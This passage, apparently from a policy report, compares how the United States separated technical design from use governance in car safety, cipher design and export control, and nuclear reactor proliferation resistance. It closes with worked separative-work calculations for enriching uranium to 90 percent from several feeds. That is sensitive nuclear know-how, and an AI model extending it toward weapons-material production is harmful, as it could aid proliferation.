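The federal government could order a carmaker to change a car, but under the Highway Safety Act it had to bargain with states over how people drove. It offered states money for work such as driver education, licensing, accident records and emergency care, and it could withhold a tenth of a state's federal highway construction money if the state had no approved programme. In the mid-1970s it tried to use this penalty against states that did not require all motorcycle riders to wear helmets. Congress took away that power in 1976, and many states then repealed or weakened their helmet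 laws.

The 1966 laws separated technical safety from use governance by statute and by regulated party, but not by agency. Haddon ran both programmes, and officials soon referred to his two agencies as one bureau. In 1970 the bureau became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), independent of the federal road-building agency. Frank Turner, who ran the road-building agency, had proposed the separation because the safety staff had "a different frame of mind". The more lasting division was between federal regulation of vehicles and state regulation of drivers, which became awkward once companies built self-driving cars.

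Courts also had to decide whether manufacturers had a duty to design cars for crashes. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that they did not, because colliding with things was not part of a car's intended purpose, even if the manufacturer could foresee it. Another appeals court rejected this argument two years later in *Larsen v. General Motors*, brought by a man whose Corvair's steering column had struck his head in a head-on collision. It held that manufacturers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in collisions, because collisions are a foreseeable part of normal driving.

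Most American courts came to follow *Larsen*, and the court that decided *Evans* abandoned its rule in 1977. Under *Larsen*, a manufacturer is liable only for the additional injury that its design causes. A careless driver can therefore be responsible for the crash while the manufacturer is responsible for making the injuries worse. This helps keep vehicle design separate from driver conduct, because a court can judge the design without excusing the driving. It also means that engineers cannot define a safe car as one that performs well when driven carefully.

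### Death rates and lives saved

In 1960, 5.2 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is how car safety has improved over the past 60 years* (2021). By 2019 the rate had fallen to 1.11. The rate is more informative than the number of deaths because Americans now drive about four times as far as in 1960, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the cars.

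The most careful attempt to separate the causes is *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), by a NHTSA statistician. The death rate per mile for people in cars, pickup trucks, vans and SUVs fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimated that vehicle technology, including greater use of seat belts, cut the risk by 56 percent. Everything else, such as better roads, less drunk driving, faster ambulances and an older population of drivers, cut the remaining risk by an estimated 57 percent. Together, these cuts left 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19 percent, of the original rate.

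Most of the improvement from factors other than vehicle technology came between 1965 and 1975, when many Interstate highways opened and the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years. Vehicle technology had reduced risk by less than 10 percent by 1975, partly because many older cars were still on the road, and most of its benefit came after 1984. The fall in the death rate soon after the 1966 laws passed is therefore poor evidence that the vehicle standards worked, but the later fall is much better evidence.

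Kahane's estimate of lives saved starts with records of people who died. NHTSA had already measured how much each technology reduced the risk of death, typically by comparing vehicles made just before and just after its introduction. Kahane used those results to work out how many more people would have died in the same crashes without the technology. His example is 1,000 drivers who die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 equipment. Steering columns that collapse on impact would have cut the deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510, and air bags would have cut those by 25.3 percent, to about 381.

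The method gives 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012 when applied to the real records. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a later federal estimate of more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019.

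Nobody can observe these numbers directly. Jensen, a journalist, quotes NHTSA's admission that no database holds all the data needed for an exact count. The agency also has an interest in showing that its rules work. In its announcement, NHTSA credits its standards with saving all 860,000 lives, although manufacturers installed some of the technology before any rule required it or went beyond the rules. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, separated these voluntary improvements from the required ones and attributed 63 percent of the net benefits to the federal requirements. Published crash-test ratings also encouraged better designs. NHTSA started its ratings in the late 1970s, and in 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began testing cars in ways that went beyond the federal standards.

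Even so, the standards look well worth their cost. Simons and colleagues estimated that the safety equipment, including the fuel needed to carry its weight, cost just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars and produced benefits worth $17.3 trillion. Most of that is the value they placed on longer life and better health, but the savings in medical care, lost work, property damage and similar costs alone came to $3.7 trillion.

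Road deaths still depend heavily on how people drive. The death rate rose from 1.11 per 100 million miles in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, then fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Vehicle technology cannot explain a rise that large, since the cars on the road change only slowly. The rate fell further in the first half of 2026, to 1.02, the second-lowest half-year rate on record, with an estimated 16,750 deaths, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

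### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers would cancel out the benefit of safer cars by driving faster. Fast driving saves time but adds risk. If a belt and a padded dashboard make a crash less likely to kill the driver, the driver has less reason to slow down. Engineers who assume that driving stays the same would overestimate how many lives their devices save. Pedestrians could be worse off, because belts and padded dashboards don't protect them from faster cars.

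Peltzman built a statistical model of death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers. He projected the rates to 1972 and compared them with the actual rates. Studies of the equipment implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the regulations, but he found about as many deaths as the model predicted without them. Occupant deaths seemed to have fallen while pedestrian deaths had risen, and he concluded that drivers had offset the benefit almost completely.

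Peltzman ran his test early. If Kahane is right that vehicle technology had reduced occupants' risk by less than 10 percent by 1975, Peltzman was looking for a small effect in a short series of annual figures, while the driving population was also changing quickly. A model could easily miss an effect that small even if drivers had not changed their behaviour.

Later researchers had better data. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), Leon Robertson compared cars built to different federal standards and found fewer occupant deaths per mile in the regulated cars, with no matching rise in pedestrian deaths. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used differences in when states adopted seat-belt laws to test whether belts made people drive recklessly.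 If they did, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen with belt use, but Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of such a rise. They also found that belt use saved lives, though considerably fewer than NHTSA's figures implied.

However, Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner found in *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?* (1995) that drivers of cars with air bags seemed to take more risks. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because people who chose to buy early air-bag cars may have driven differently anyway. State belt laws are a better test because they led people to buckle up who had not chosen to do so.

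Kahane's figures also provide a check on the claim that worse driving cancelled out the gains from safer cars. With each kind of risk set at 100 in 1960, the vehicle part fell from 87 to 44 between 1983 and 2012. To cancel that out, the "everything else" part would have had to rise from 51 to about 100, but it fell to 43. Better medicine and less drunk driving could be hiding a partial offset, and the figures don't cover pedestrians. Kahane's method would also miss any extra crashes that safer cars encouraged, and would count the people who survived them as lives saved. Most likely, drivers offset some of the benefit in some circumstances, but nowhere near all of it.

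### Seat belts

Seat belts show how vehicle design and traffic law depended on each other. In 1966, according to Time, 30 percent of American cars had belts, and 36 percent of the drivers who had them wore them all the time, so only about one driver in nine always wore a belt. The director of Cornell's crash-injury research estimated that universal use would save more than 17,000 lives a year.

Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but no rule required everyone to wear them (24/7 Wall St., 2022). NHTSA could regulate manufacturers, but only the states could readily regulate the people in the seats, and for sixteen years no state passed a general law requiring adults to buckle up. The federal government briefly tried to increase belt use through vehicle design, with a 1974 rule that led most manufacturers to install a device that kept the engine from starting until people in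 the front seats fastened their belts. Otherwise, most belts went unused. In 1984, federal observers in nineteen cities saw about 14 percent of drivers wearing one.

New York's law took effect at the end of that year, and many other states soon followed, partly because of a deal the federal government had offered in July 1984. NHTSA would require air bags or belts that fastened themselves, but would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers then paid for a campaign to persuade state legislatures. Too few of the resulting laws met the federal conditions, so carmakers had to install automatic protection anyway.

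By 1987 belt use in the nineteen cities had reached 42 percent. Kahane found that the vehicle part of the risk fell abruptly only from 1984 to 1988, because millions of people began wearing belts that had been in their cars for years. *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*, by Polson, Werth and Enriquez, reports that the first national survey found 58 percent of people wearing belts in 1994, when 47 states had some kind of belt law. Safe Home Alabama's *Seat Belt Use in 2024* gives a figure of 91.2 percent for adults in front seats that year, and NHTSA found no significant change in front-seat use in 2025.

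Publicity campaigns and reminder chimes probably helped along with the laws, but enforcement still makes a difference. In 2025, NHTSA again found that belt use is higher in states where police can stop a car just because someone is unbelted than in states where police need another reason or where adults aren't required to buckle up.

Unbelted people made up 48.4 percent of occupant deaths in 2024, according to the National Safety Council. If about 9 percent of people ride unbelted, their death rate is roughly ten times that of everyone else. The lack of a belt explains only part of that difference. Belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent in the front seats of cars and 60 percent in light trucks, so unbelted people would be about two to two and a half times as likely to die in the same crashes. The 9 percent figure may also be too low, because observers count belts only in daylight and fewer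 people may wear them at night. The rest of the difference probably comes from how these people drive, since someone who won't wear a belt may also be more likely to speed or drink.

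## How cipher design and export control became separate

Ciphers, like reactors, began under government control. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) dominated American cryptography. It designed ciphers to protect US government messages and broke the ciphers of other governments. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes only a small commercial market in those years, and the best techniques were secret. Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019) calls the NSA's position a monopoly "in practice if not in law", because few people outside government used ciphers regularly.

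NSA's two jobs helped each other, since people who break codes learn how to make better ones. They also conflicted, because any good cipher that NSA gave to American banks could reach the foreign governments it was spying on.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which set computing standards for federal agencies, wanted a cipher for unclassified government data. It asked NSA for help and in 1973 invited companies to submit designs. IBM had been working on a cipher since 1971, when Lloyds Bank asked it how to secure cash machines. A revised version of IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Private companies did not have to use it, but many did. By 1986 NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES.

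A declassified NSA history describes a dispute inside the agency over whether to help with the standard. Some staff argued that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading the enemy's. Once the agency had decided to take part, it discussed how to limit the damage to its code-breaking. A single standard was attractive partly because it might drive out competing ciphers, leaving NSA with fewer to worry about.

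Censors removed the next passage from the declassified text, but the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes what appears to be the full version. According to that version, NSA helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys. NSA also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 binary digits, or bits, to 48, and they compromised on 56. An earlier IBM design had used a 128-bit key.

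Outside cryptographers suspected that NSA had also hidden a weakness in the cipher's internal tables. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), concluded that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. The critics were not satisfied, partly because IBM, at NSA's request, would not explain how it had chosen the tables.

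### Why the tables made DES stronger

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks. It splits each block in half and scrambles the halves in sixteen rounds. Each round combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight tables that each replace six bits with four, and uses the output to change the other half. The tables are the only nonlinear part of DES, which roughly means that without them an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations.

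An attack called differential cryptanalysis looks for patterns in these tables. DES combines bits with an operation called "exclusive or", written ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. If *a* and *b* are parts of two messages and *k* is part of the key, then:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Because the key cancels out, an attacker who gets someone's machine to encipher two messages with a chosen difference knows what difference enters a table in the first round. If the table often turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can guess the difference entering the next round, and repeat this for later rounds. When the final output matches the guess, the attacker learns something about the key.

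IBM chose its tables to make such guesses unreliable. For any input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and IBM allowed no more than eight of them to give the same output difference. A guess about one table is therefore right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced differences to spread through many tables. The best pattern left to an attacker involves three tables in every second round, and the chance that it survives one of those rounds is:

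7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

The best published attack of this kind works only if the pattern survives six times, which happens about once in 234⁶ attempts. The attack is impractical because the attacker would need roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁴ pieces of chosen text, all enciphered on the victim's own machine.

In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After talks with NSA, they kept the attack secret because it worked against many other ciphers. The academic cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began developing it independently in 1988. Coppersmith helped design DES and wanted to defend its reputation, but his account is consistent with Biham and Shamir's results, which supports it: their attack needs an enormous amount of text to break DES. It is less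 clear who deserves credit for strengthening DES against the attack. Coppersmith describes the work as IBM's, while the National Research Council attributes some of the improvement to changes that NSA suggested.

The secrecy protected NSA's ability to break other ciphers, but for more than a decade it also kept DES users from knowing whether the cipher's tables had been strengthened or sabotaged.

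### Why the short key made it weaker

Good tables don't protect a cipher against an attacker who tries every key. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible values. At a government workshop in 1976, officials said a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million that would complete the search in between six months and ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists the Senate committee's staff consulted thought DES would be good enough for at least five to ten years.

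The government was still endorsing DES in 1993. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* gives the time as 22 hours and 15 minutes, but that figure seems to come from a January 1999 search that used the machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers.

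A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, which was the usual limit for exported software in the 1990s. The table applies the speed of the 1998 machine to other key lengths, assuming that it finds the key after trying the same share of the possibilities:

| Key length | Where it comes from | Possible keys | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export limit from 1992 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3 seconds |
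| 48 bits | NSA's preference for DES | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 13 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 56 hours |
| 64 bits | IBM's preference for DES | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 20 months |
| 128 bits | Minimum for the successor to DES | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 30 billion billion years |

A short key therefore gave NSA an advantage over criminals and foreign spies only for as long as it had much better machines.

### NSA loses control of research

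While DES was becoming a standard, academics began to publish important work on ciphers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. According to NSA's history, the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public".

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society of engineers that papers at its upcoming conference might break export law. The Senate committee's staff concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. NSA's history gives the same account but adds that he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency. Hellman's university consulted its lawyers, and the presentation went ahead.

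Nuclear officials had much stronger powers, because the Atomic Energy Act made information about bomb design secret from the moment anyone thought of it. NSA wanted something similar for ciphers. Its director, Bobby Inman, publicly worried that the government had too little control over cryptography outside NSA. But in 1980 the Justice Department concluded that using the export rules against publications would be unconstitutional. Researchers instead agreed to show papers to NSA voluntarily, and by 1982 they had submitted 25 without trouble.

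Congress separated the tasks further in 1987. NSA had announced that it would stop endorsing DES products and promote its own secret designs, which alarmed banks that had already bought DES equipment. The Computer Security Act gave responsibility for civilian standards to the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST belonged to the Department of Commerce and had more reason than NSA to consider what businesses needed. The separation was only partial because NSA still advised NIST on ciphers and the government on which ciphers companies could export.

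### The 40-bit rule

American law treated ciphers as munitions, so a company generally needed a licence from the State Department to export a product for keeping messages secret. The Department of Commerce had a separate list for dual-use goods, with much lighter rules. For example, it had to make licensing decisions within a time limit, and companies could challenge those decisions before a judge.

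In 1992 NSA and the software industry agreed on a way for mass-market software to move to the less restrictive export list. The product had to use one of two approved ciphers, with a key of no more than 40 bits, and prevent users from changing the encryption. To prove compliance, the company encrypted a test message from the State Department and sent back the result. Stronger ciphers were allowed for bank transactions, and the State Department usually licensed them for American companies' foreign branches.

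The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40-bit keys and suspected a political compromise. According to Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, a 1992 personal computer could find such a key in about a month. Diffie and Landau explain that NSA wanted to restrict even weak ciphers because it had to decide within a fraction of a second whether an intercepted message was worth recording. If even a few percent of the world's messages used 40-bit keys, NSA could not sort through them fast enough. The same key gave little protection to a company whose rival was willing to spend a month on one valuable message.

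Attackers soon needed much less time to break export-grade encryption. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break, in eight days, a message protected by Netscape's export-grade web software. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 computer. A year later someone found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

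The law put no limit on ciphers Americans used at home, but the export rules weakened those too. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Selling two versions of a product was expensive, mainly because of the extra marketing and support, and foreign customers could tell that they were getting the worse one. Netscape sold Americans a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption. But foreigners could download the online version, so it had to meet the export limit. Far more Americans used that version because it was easier to get.

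The rules even weakened software that had little to do with secret messages. Kerberos, for example, checks the identity of computer users, which the export rules supposedly allowed. Because it could also encrypt messages, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code to avoid trouble.

Officials came to value the effect of export controls on how securely Americans could communicate. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, argue that the government used them at least as much to influence the domestic market as the foreign one. The Congressional Research Service reaches a similar conclusion about the Clinton administration, which doubted that it could get domestic limits through Congress.

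### The case for controls

Intelligence officials wanted to delay the spread of strong ciphers and did not expect to stop it forever. They also learned from licence applications what companies were building. They could point out that much of the traffic they intercepted was still unencrypted, and that American companies dominated the world market. Few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, so controls on American products had a wide effect.

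Law enforcement officials also wanted products to include "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority. Critics replied that drug cartels could write their own software. Officials agreed but said criminals would still have to deal with banks and airlines, whose systems police might be able to read through key recovery. After all, criminals had kept using telephones despite decades of wiretaps.

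The National Research Council assembled sixteen experts to examine the export controls, and thirteen received security clearances. Many had worked for the government, so critics expected them to support its policy. Their 1996 report found that the controls had slowed the spread of ciphers. But major powers designed their own, which American export law couldn't affect. Encryption was also rare in the United States, where it was legal, so its rarity abroad was weak evidence that the controls worked.

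The panel was also sceptical of some of the critics' evidence. A survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but the panel found serious flaws in the foreign ones whose brochures and manuals it examined. One British product accepted a key only one character long. The panel did not think comparable American products were better on average.

These findings suggest that the controls worked best against small companies and poorer governments, which were more likely to buy ready-made software. That may have been valuable to NSA, but the controls also left Americans with weaker protection. The panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended loosening the controls gradually without abolishing them, and making products with DES easy to export.

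### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. It allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the exporter promised to add key recovery within two years, and in September 1998 it announced that it would drop that condition. Under rules issued on 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to non-government customers everywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The government still reviewed products before export, and sales to most foreign governments still required a licence. In July 2000 the administration removed that requirement for European Union governments and those of eight other countries.

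Publication had made the old export rules look absurd. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with a 128-bit key, was illegal to export as software, but anyone could export a book. In 1998 the program's owner, Network Associates, announced that a Swiss company had built its own version from a book by PGP's creator, Philip Zimmermann. The spread of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, caused a similar problem, because an American project could leave out encryption and programmers abroad could add it.

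Foreign competition also grew. A 1999 study by George Washington University found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which offered strong encryption. In 1998, the United States had persuaded an international export-control group to restrict mass-market ciphers with keys longer than 64 bits. But details then emerged of Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies, and their governments became less willing to help it limit encryption.

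At home, internet businesses needed customers to trust them with credit card numbers. By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had 257 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave in so that it could write the new rules itself. They add that Vice President Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign, and that the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software with good security.

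Courts were also considering whether source code, the form in which people write programs, counts as speech under the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher online without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government issued the new export rules before that hearing.

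Two other judges sided with the government. Philip Karn could export a book of source code, but the State Department refused to let him export the same code on a disk. A judge dismissed his complaint in 1996 because the law did not let courts review what the president put on the munitions list. In 1998 another judge rejected a free-speech challenge by the law professor Peter Junger. An appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000 and held that source code is protected speech, but the government had already relaxed the rules. The speech cases threatened the controls but did not permanently overturn them, and the votes in Congress and commercial pressure probably mattered more.

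### The Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST chose the successor to DES very differently. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit designs, which had to be public and support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. It received 15 entries (Jackson, 2000, *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*). Cryptographers tried to break them over two rounds of public analysis, the second limited to five finalists. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001.

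NSA took part in this process too, but more openly. NIST published NSA's report on how fast the finalists ran in hardware, and explained its own choice in Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. Users could therefore read the arguments for and against the new standard, instead of having to trust secret design rules as users of DES had. The competition also showed that the old export policy made little sense by then, since the American government was adopting a cipher from Belgium.

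Some export rules remain. In 2021, the Commerce Department cut the paperwork for most mass-market products and open-source code but kept encryption on its control list. Companies still needed licences for exports to embargoed countries and for some sales of network equipment to foreign governments.

### Separation or surrender

On paper, the United States now clearly separates cipher design from export control. NIST sets standards for ciphers, and the Commerce Department controls their export. This separation is easy to maintain mainly because the government gave up most of its control over use. Nuclear inspectors still count plutonium, and police still stop drunk drivers, but no American official decides whether an ordinary person may have a strong cipher. Police can act against a fraud planned in encrypted messages, but they do so under fraud law.

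Diffie and Landau explain why ciphers were hard to control. A system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer looks the same as one that can protect a top-secret message. The government could not allow one and forbid the other by examining the product, so the rules it adopted in 2000 depended mainly on who the customer was. The government thus kept some control over the equipment that protects other countries' national communication networks, where intelligence agencies wanted control most. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, and they also think the earlier controls succeeded for about forty years. Use governance became unworkable only once ordinary people needed ciphers and could copy them over the internet.

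NSA approved the rules of 2000 knowing that they would leave it unable to read some messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, although there was no evidence that it had helped the attackers avoid detection. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea after several weeks.

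## Designing reactors and fuel cycles to resist weapons use

Safeguards inspectors accept a nuclear plant's design as given and check what the owner does with the material. Since the 1940s, some scientists have hoped to design reactors and fuel that are hard to use for weapons, a quality they call proliferation resistance. If this resistance were complete, the limit on use would be an engineering property, and a supplier could sell a reactor without relying on the buyer's promises.

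Nobody has managed to design reactors and fuel cycles that resist weapons use. In *Proliferation Resistance*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Pilat (2009) wrote that the hope of doing so had returned "again and again" with little practical result. The main exception is replacing the fuel in research reactors, which is hard to repeat with power reactors.

### From denaturing to the 2002 definition

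The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 described inspection as unreliable and proposed relying partly on "denaturing". Just as manufacturers add something to industrial alcohol to make it undrinkable, the report proposed adding something to uranium-235 and plutonium so that they would still work in reactors but not in any bomb then known. It acknowledged that a government could remove the additive. This would take considerable skill and a complicated plant, though the plant could be smaller than the wartime ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The report therefore claimed only that denaturing would make building a bomb slower and harder.

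Denaturing, which means mixing in isotopes that make nuclear material harder to use in weapons, worked fairly well for uranium. The added isotope is uranium-238, and removing it requires enriching the uranium again. Denaturing worked badly for plutonium. Plutonium from power reactors contains isotopes that make a bomb harder to design, but the US government has shown that such a bomb can work (Cosgrove and Read, 2024, *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*).

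Interest revived in the late 1970s, when governments expected nuclear power to grow quickly and worried about the use of plutonium as fuel. The United States ran a Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program, and an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation examined similar questions. A task force for the US Department of Energy took up the subject again in 2000. According to Pilat, these later studies reinforced the view that there was no simple technical fix, but still expressed great hope for proliferation resistance.

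Most specialists now define proliferation resistance as the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that makes it harder for a state to divert nuclear material, produce it in secret or misuse the technology to acquire nuclear weapons. This definition dates from an IAEA meeting in Como, Italy, in October 2002. Resistance comes from "intrinsic features" of the technical design, such as fuel that contains little plutonium, and from "extrinsic measures" that governments decide on, such as treaties and safeguards agreements. A design feature that helps inspectors, such as a good place for a camera, counts as intrinsic.

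Accepting this definition means giving up much of the original hope, because it makes the property engineers are supposed to provide depend partly on institutions. The same reactor can be more resistant in a country that admits inspectors than in one that expels them. The IAEA's own assessment project goes further and holds that neither design features nor institutional measures are sufficient alone. The definition also covers only misuse by states. Theft and sabotage fall under nuclear security, although some of the same design features affect both proliferation resistance and security.

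### The Generation IV method

Zentner's *Nuclear Proliferation* compares the two main approaches to assessing proliferation resistance. In one, experts score a list of barriers. A French industry group, for example, divided the route to a bomb into diversion, transport, transformation and weapon fabrication, scored the barriers at each phase and added the scores into an index. In the other, analysts follow particular routes that a state might take. The Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on new kinds of reactor, chose this approach for the working group it set up in December 2002.

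The analysts first define a threat by specifying who the adversary is, what it can do and what it wants. They then list pathways, or ways to get the material. Each pathway has three stages: acquiring the material, processing it and making a weapon, though the forum's studies normally leave out the last. Next, the analysts estimate how the nuclear system would respond, including what would physically hinder the adversary and what inspectors would notice. They describe the result with six measures.

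Suppose a government with ordinary industrial skills secretly wants 8 kg of plutonium, which the IAEA calls one significant quantity. With a light-water reactor, the usual kind of power reactor, it might take two spent fuel assemblies from the cooling pool, since each contains roughly 5 kg of plutonium. With a fast reactor, which does not slow its neutrons down and can produce more plutonium than it uses, it might take a little material at a time from a reprocessing plant on the same site. The entries in the table are rough judgements, not findings of the forum.

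| Measure | Spent fuel from a light-water reactor | Material from the fast reactor's reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | High: the state needs a hidden plant to separate plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel | Lower: the declared plant has already done much of the separation |
| Time | Long, unless the hidden plant already exists | Shorter processing, but small thefts take time to add up |
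| Cost to the state | Mostly the cost of the hidden plant | Lower, because the state needs less extra equipment |
| Chance of detection | High at the pool, where inspectors count assemblies; uncertain at the hidden plant | Lower for each theft, because measurement errors can hide it |
| Cost of safeguards | Low | High: inspectors need many instruments and frequent measurements |
| Type of material | Reactor-grade plutonium | Plutonium, possibly still mixed with other heavy elements |

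The light-water reactor does better on most of these measures, but only for this pathway. It needs enriched uranium, and a government could build an enrichment plant to supply it and then use that plant to enrich uranium for a bomb. After the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network spread centrifuge technology, some analysts questioned whether reactors without reprocessing were as resistant to weapons use as people had assumed.

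Assessments of this kind have helped designers. Zentner reports that a study of the ACR-1000, a Canadian reactor design, led to changes that made the design easier to safeguard without compromising other requirements. Another study, of a proposed South Korean fuel cycle, found that the system's robustness depended on how all its parts worked together, and that adding barriers was not enough by itself.

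### Doubts about scoring

The Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, asked the National Academies whether such assessments helped decision-makers. The Academies' committee found that officials had rarely used the standard frameworks. Officials preferred to assemble a team of experts for each case, and said the frameworks had not revealed problems they didn't already know about.

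The committee criticized the frameworks on technical grounds for looking more objective than they are. The scores come from experts, and assessors often kept poor records of how they obtained them. The assessors also failed to test how much the result would change if the experts were wrong. For a fuel cycle twenty or thirty years away, nobody knows how the pipes will be laid out or which country will own the plant, and both can matter more than the fuel's composition.

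Adding or averaging scores can also hide an easy pathway. Suppose two fuel cycles each have two pathways, rated for difficulty out of ten. The first cycle scores 9 and 2, and the second scores 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, but a government would take the pathway rated 2. The forum's method partly avoids this problem by keeping pathways separate.

Reactor-safety engineers already have a mature way to estimate risk, and the committee considered borrowing it. Some analysts define proliferation risk using three quantities for each pathway: the probability that a state chooses it (L), the probability that it succeeds (P) and the consequences (C). The total, in its simplest form, is:

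Risk = Σ (L × P × C)

A safety engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many pumps. The likelihood of proliferation is harder to estimate because there are few cases, governments keep the details secret, and a government can change its plan when it learns which pathway inspectors are watching. The committee thought nonproliferation analysts could learn from safety engineers' methods for questioning experts and recording uncertainty, but it did not support a larger research programme on the frameworks.

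### How much work enriched fuel saves

Some parts of proliferation resistance do have a firm physical basis. Enrichment effort is one. To calculate it in separative work units, engineers first assign a value to uranium in which a fraction *x* of the atoms is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, called tails, the work is:

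Separative work = P × V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

The amount of feed follows from the fact that no uranium-235 disappears:

F = P × (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails)

With feed at 20 percent, product at 90 percent and tails at 0.3 percent, each kilogram of product needs 0.897/0.197, or 4.55 kg, of feed and leaves 3.55 kg of tails. The work is 1.76 + 20.51 − 3.79, or about 18.5 units. One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent, so it takes about 510 units. The table compares this with two other starting points, also with 0.3 percent tails. The last column is for a plant that can do 5,000 units a year and excludes the time its operators need to rearrange it.

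| Starting material | Feed needed | Separative work | Share of the work already done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | None | 56 weeks |
| Power-reactor fuel, 5% | 530 kg | 1,540 units | 71% | 16 weeks |
| Uranium at 20% | 126 kg | 510 units | 90% | 5 weeks |

Most of the effort comes early because the plant has to process much more uranium at that stage. The result also depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste, called tails. A government with plenty of 20 percent uranium could leave more uranium-235 in the tails and finish with less work, but it would use more feed.

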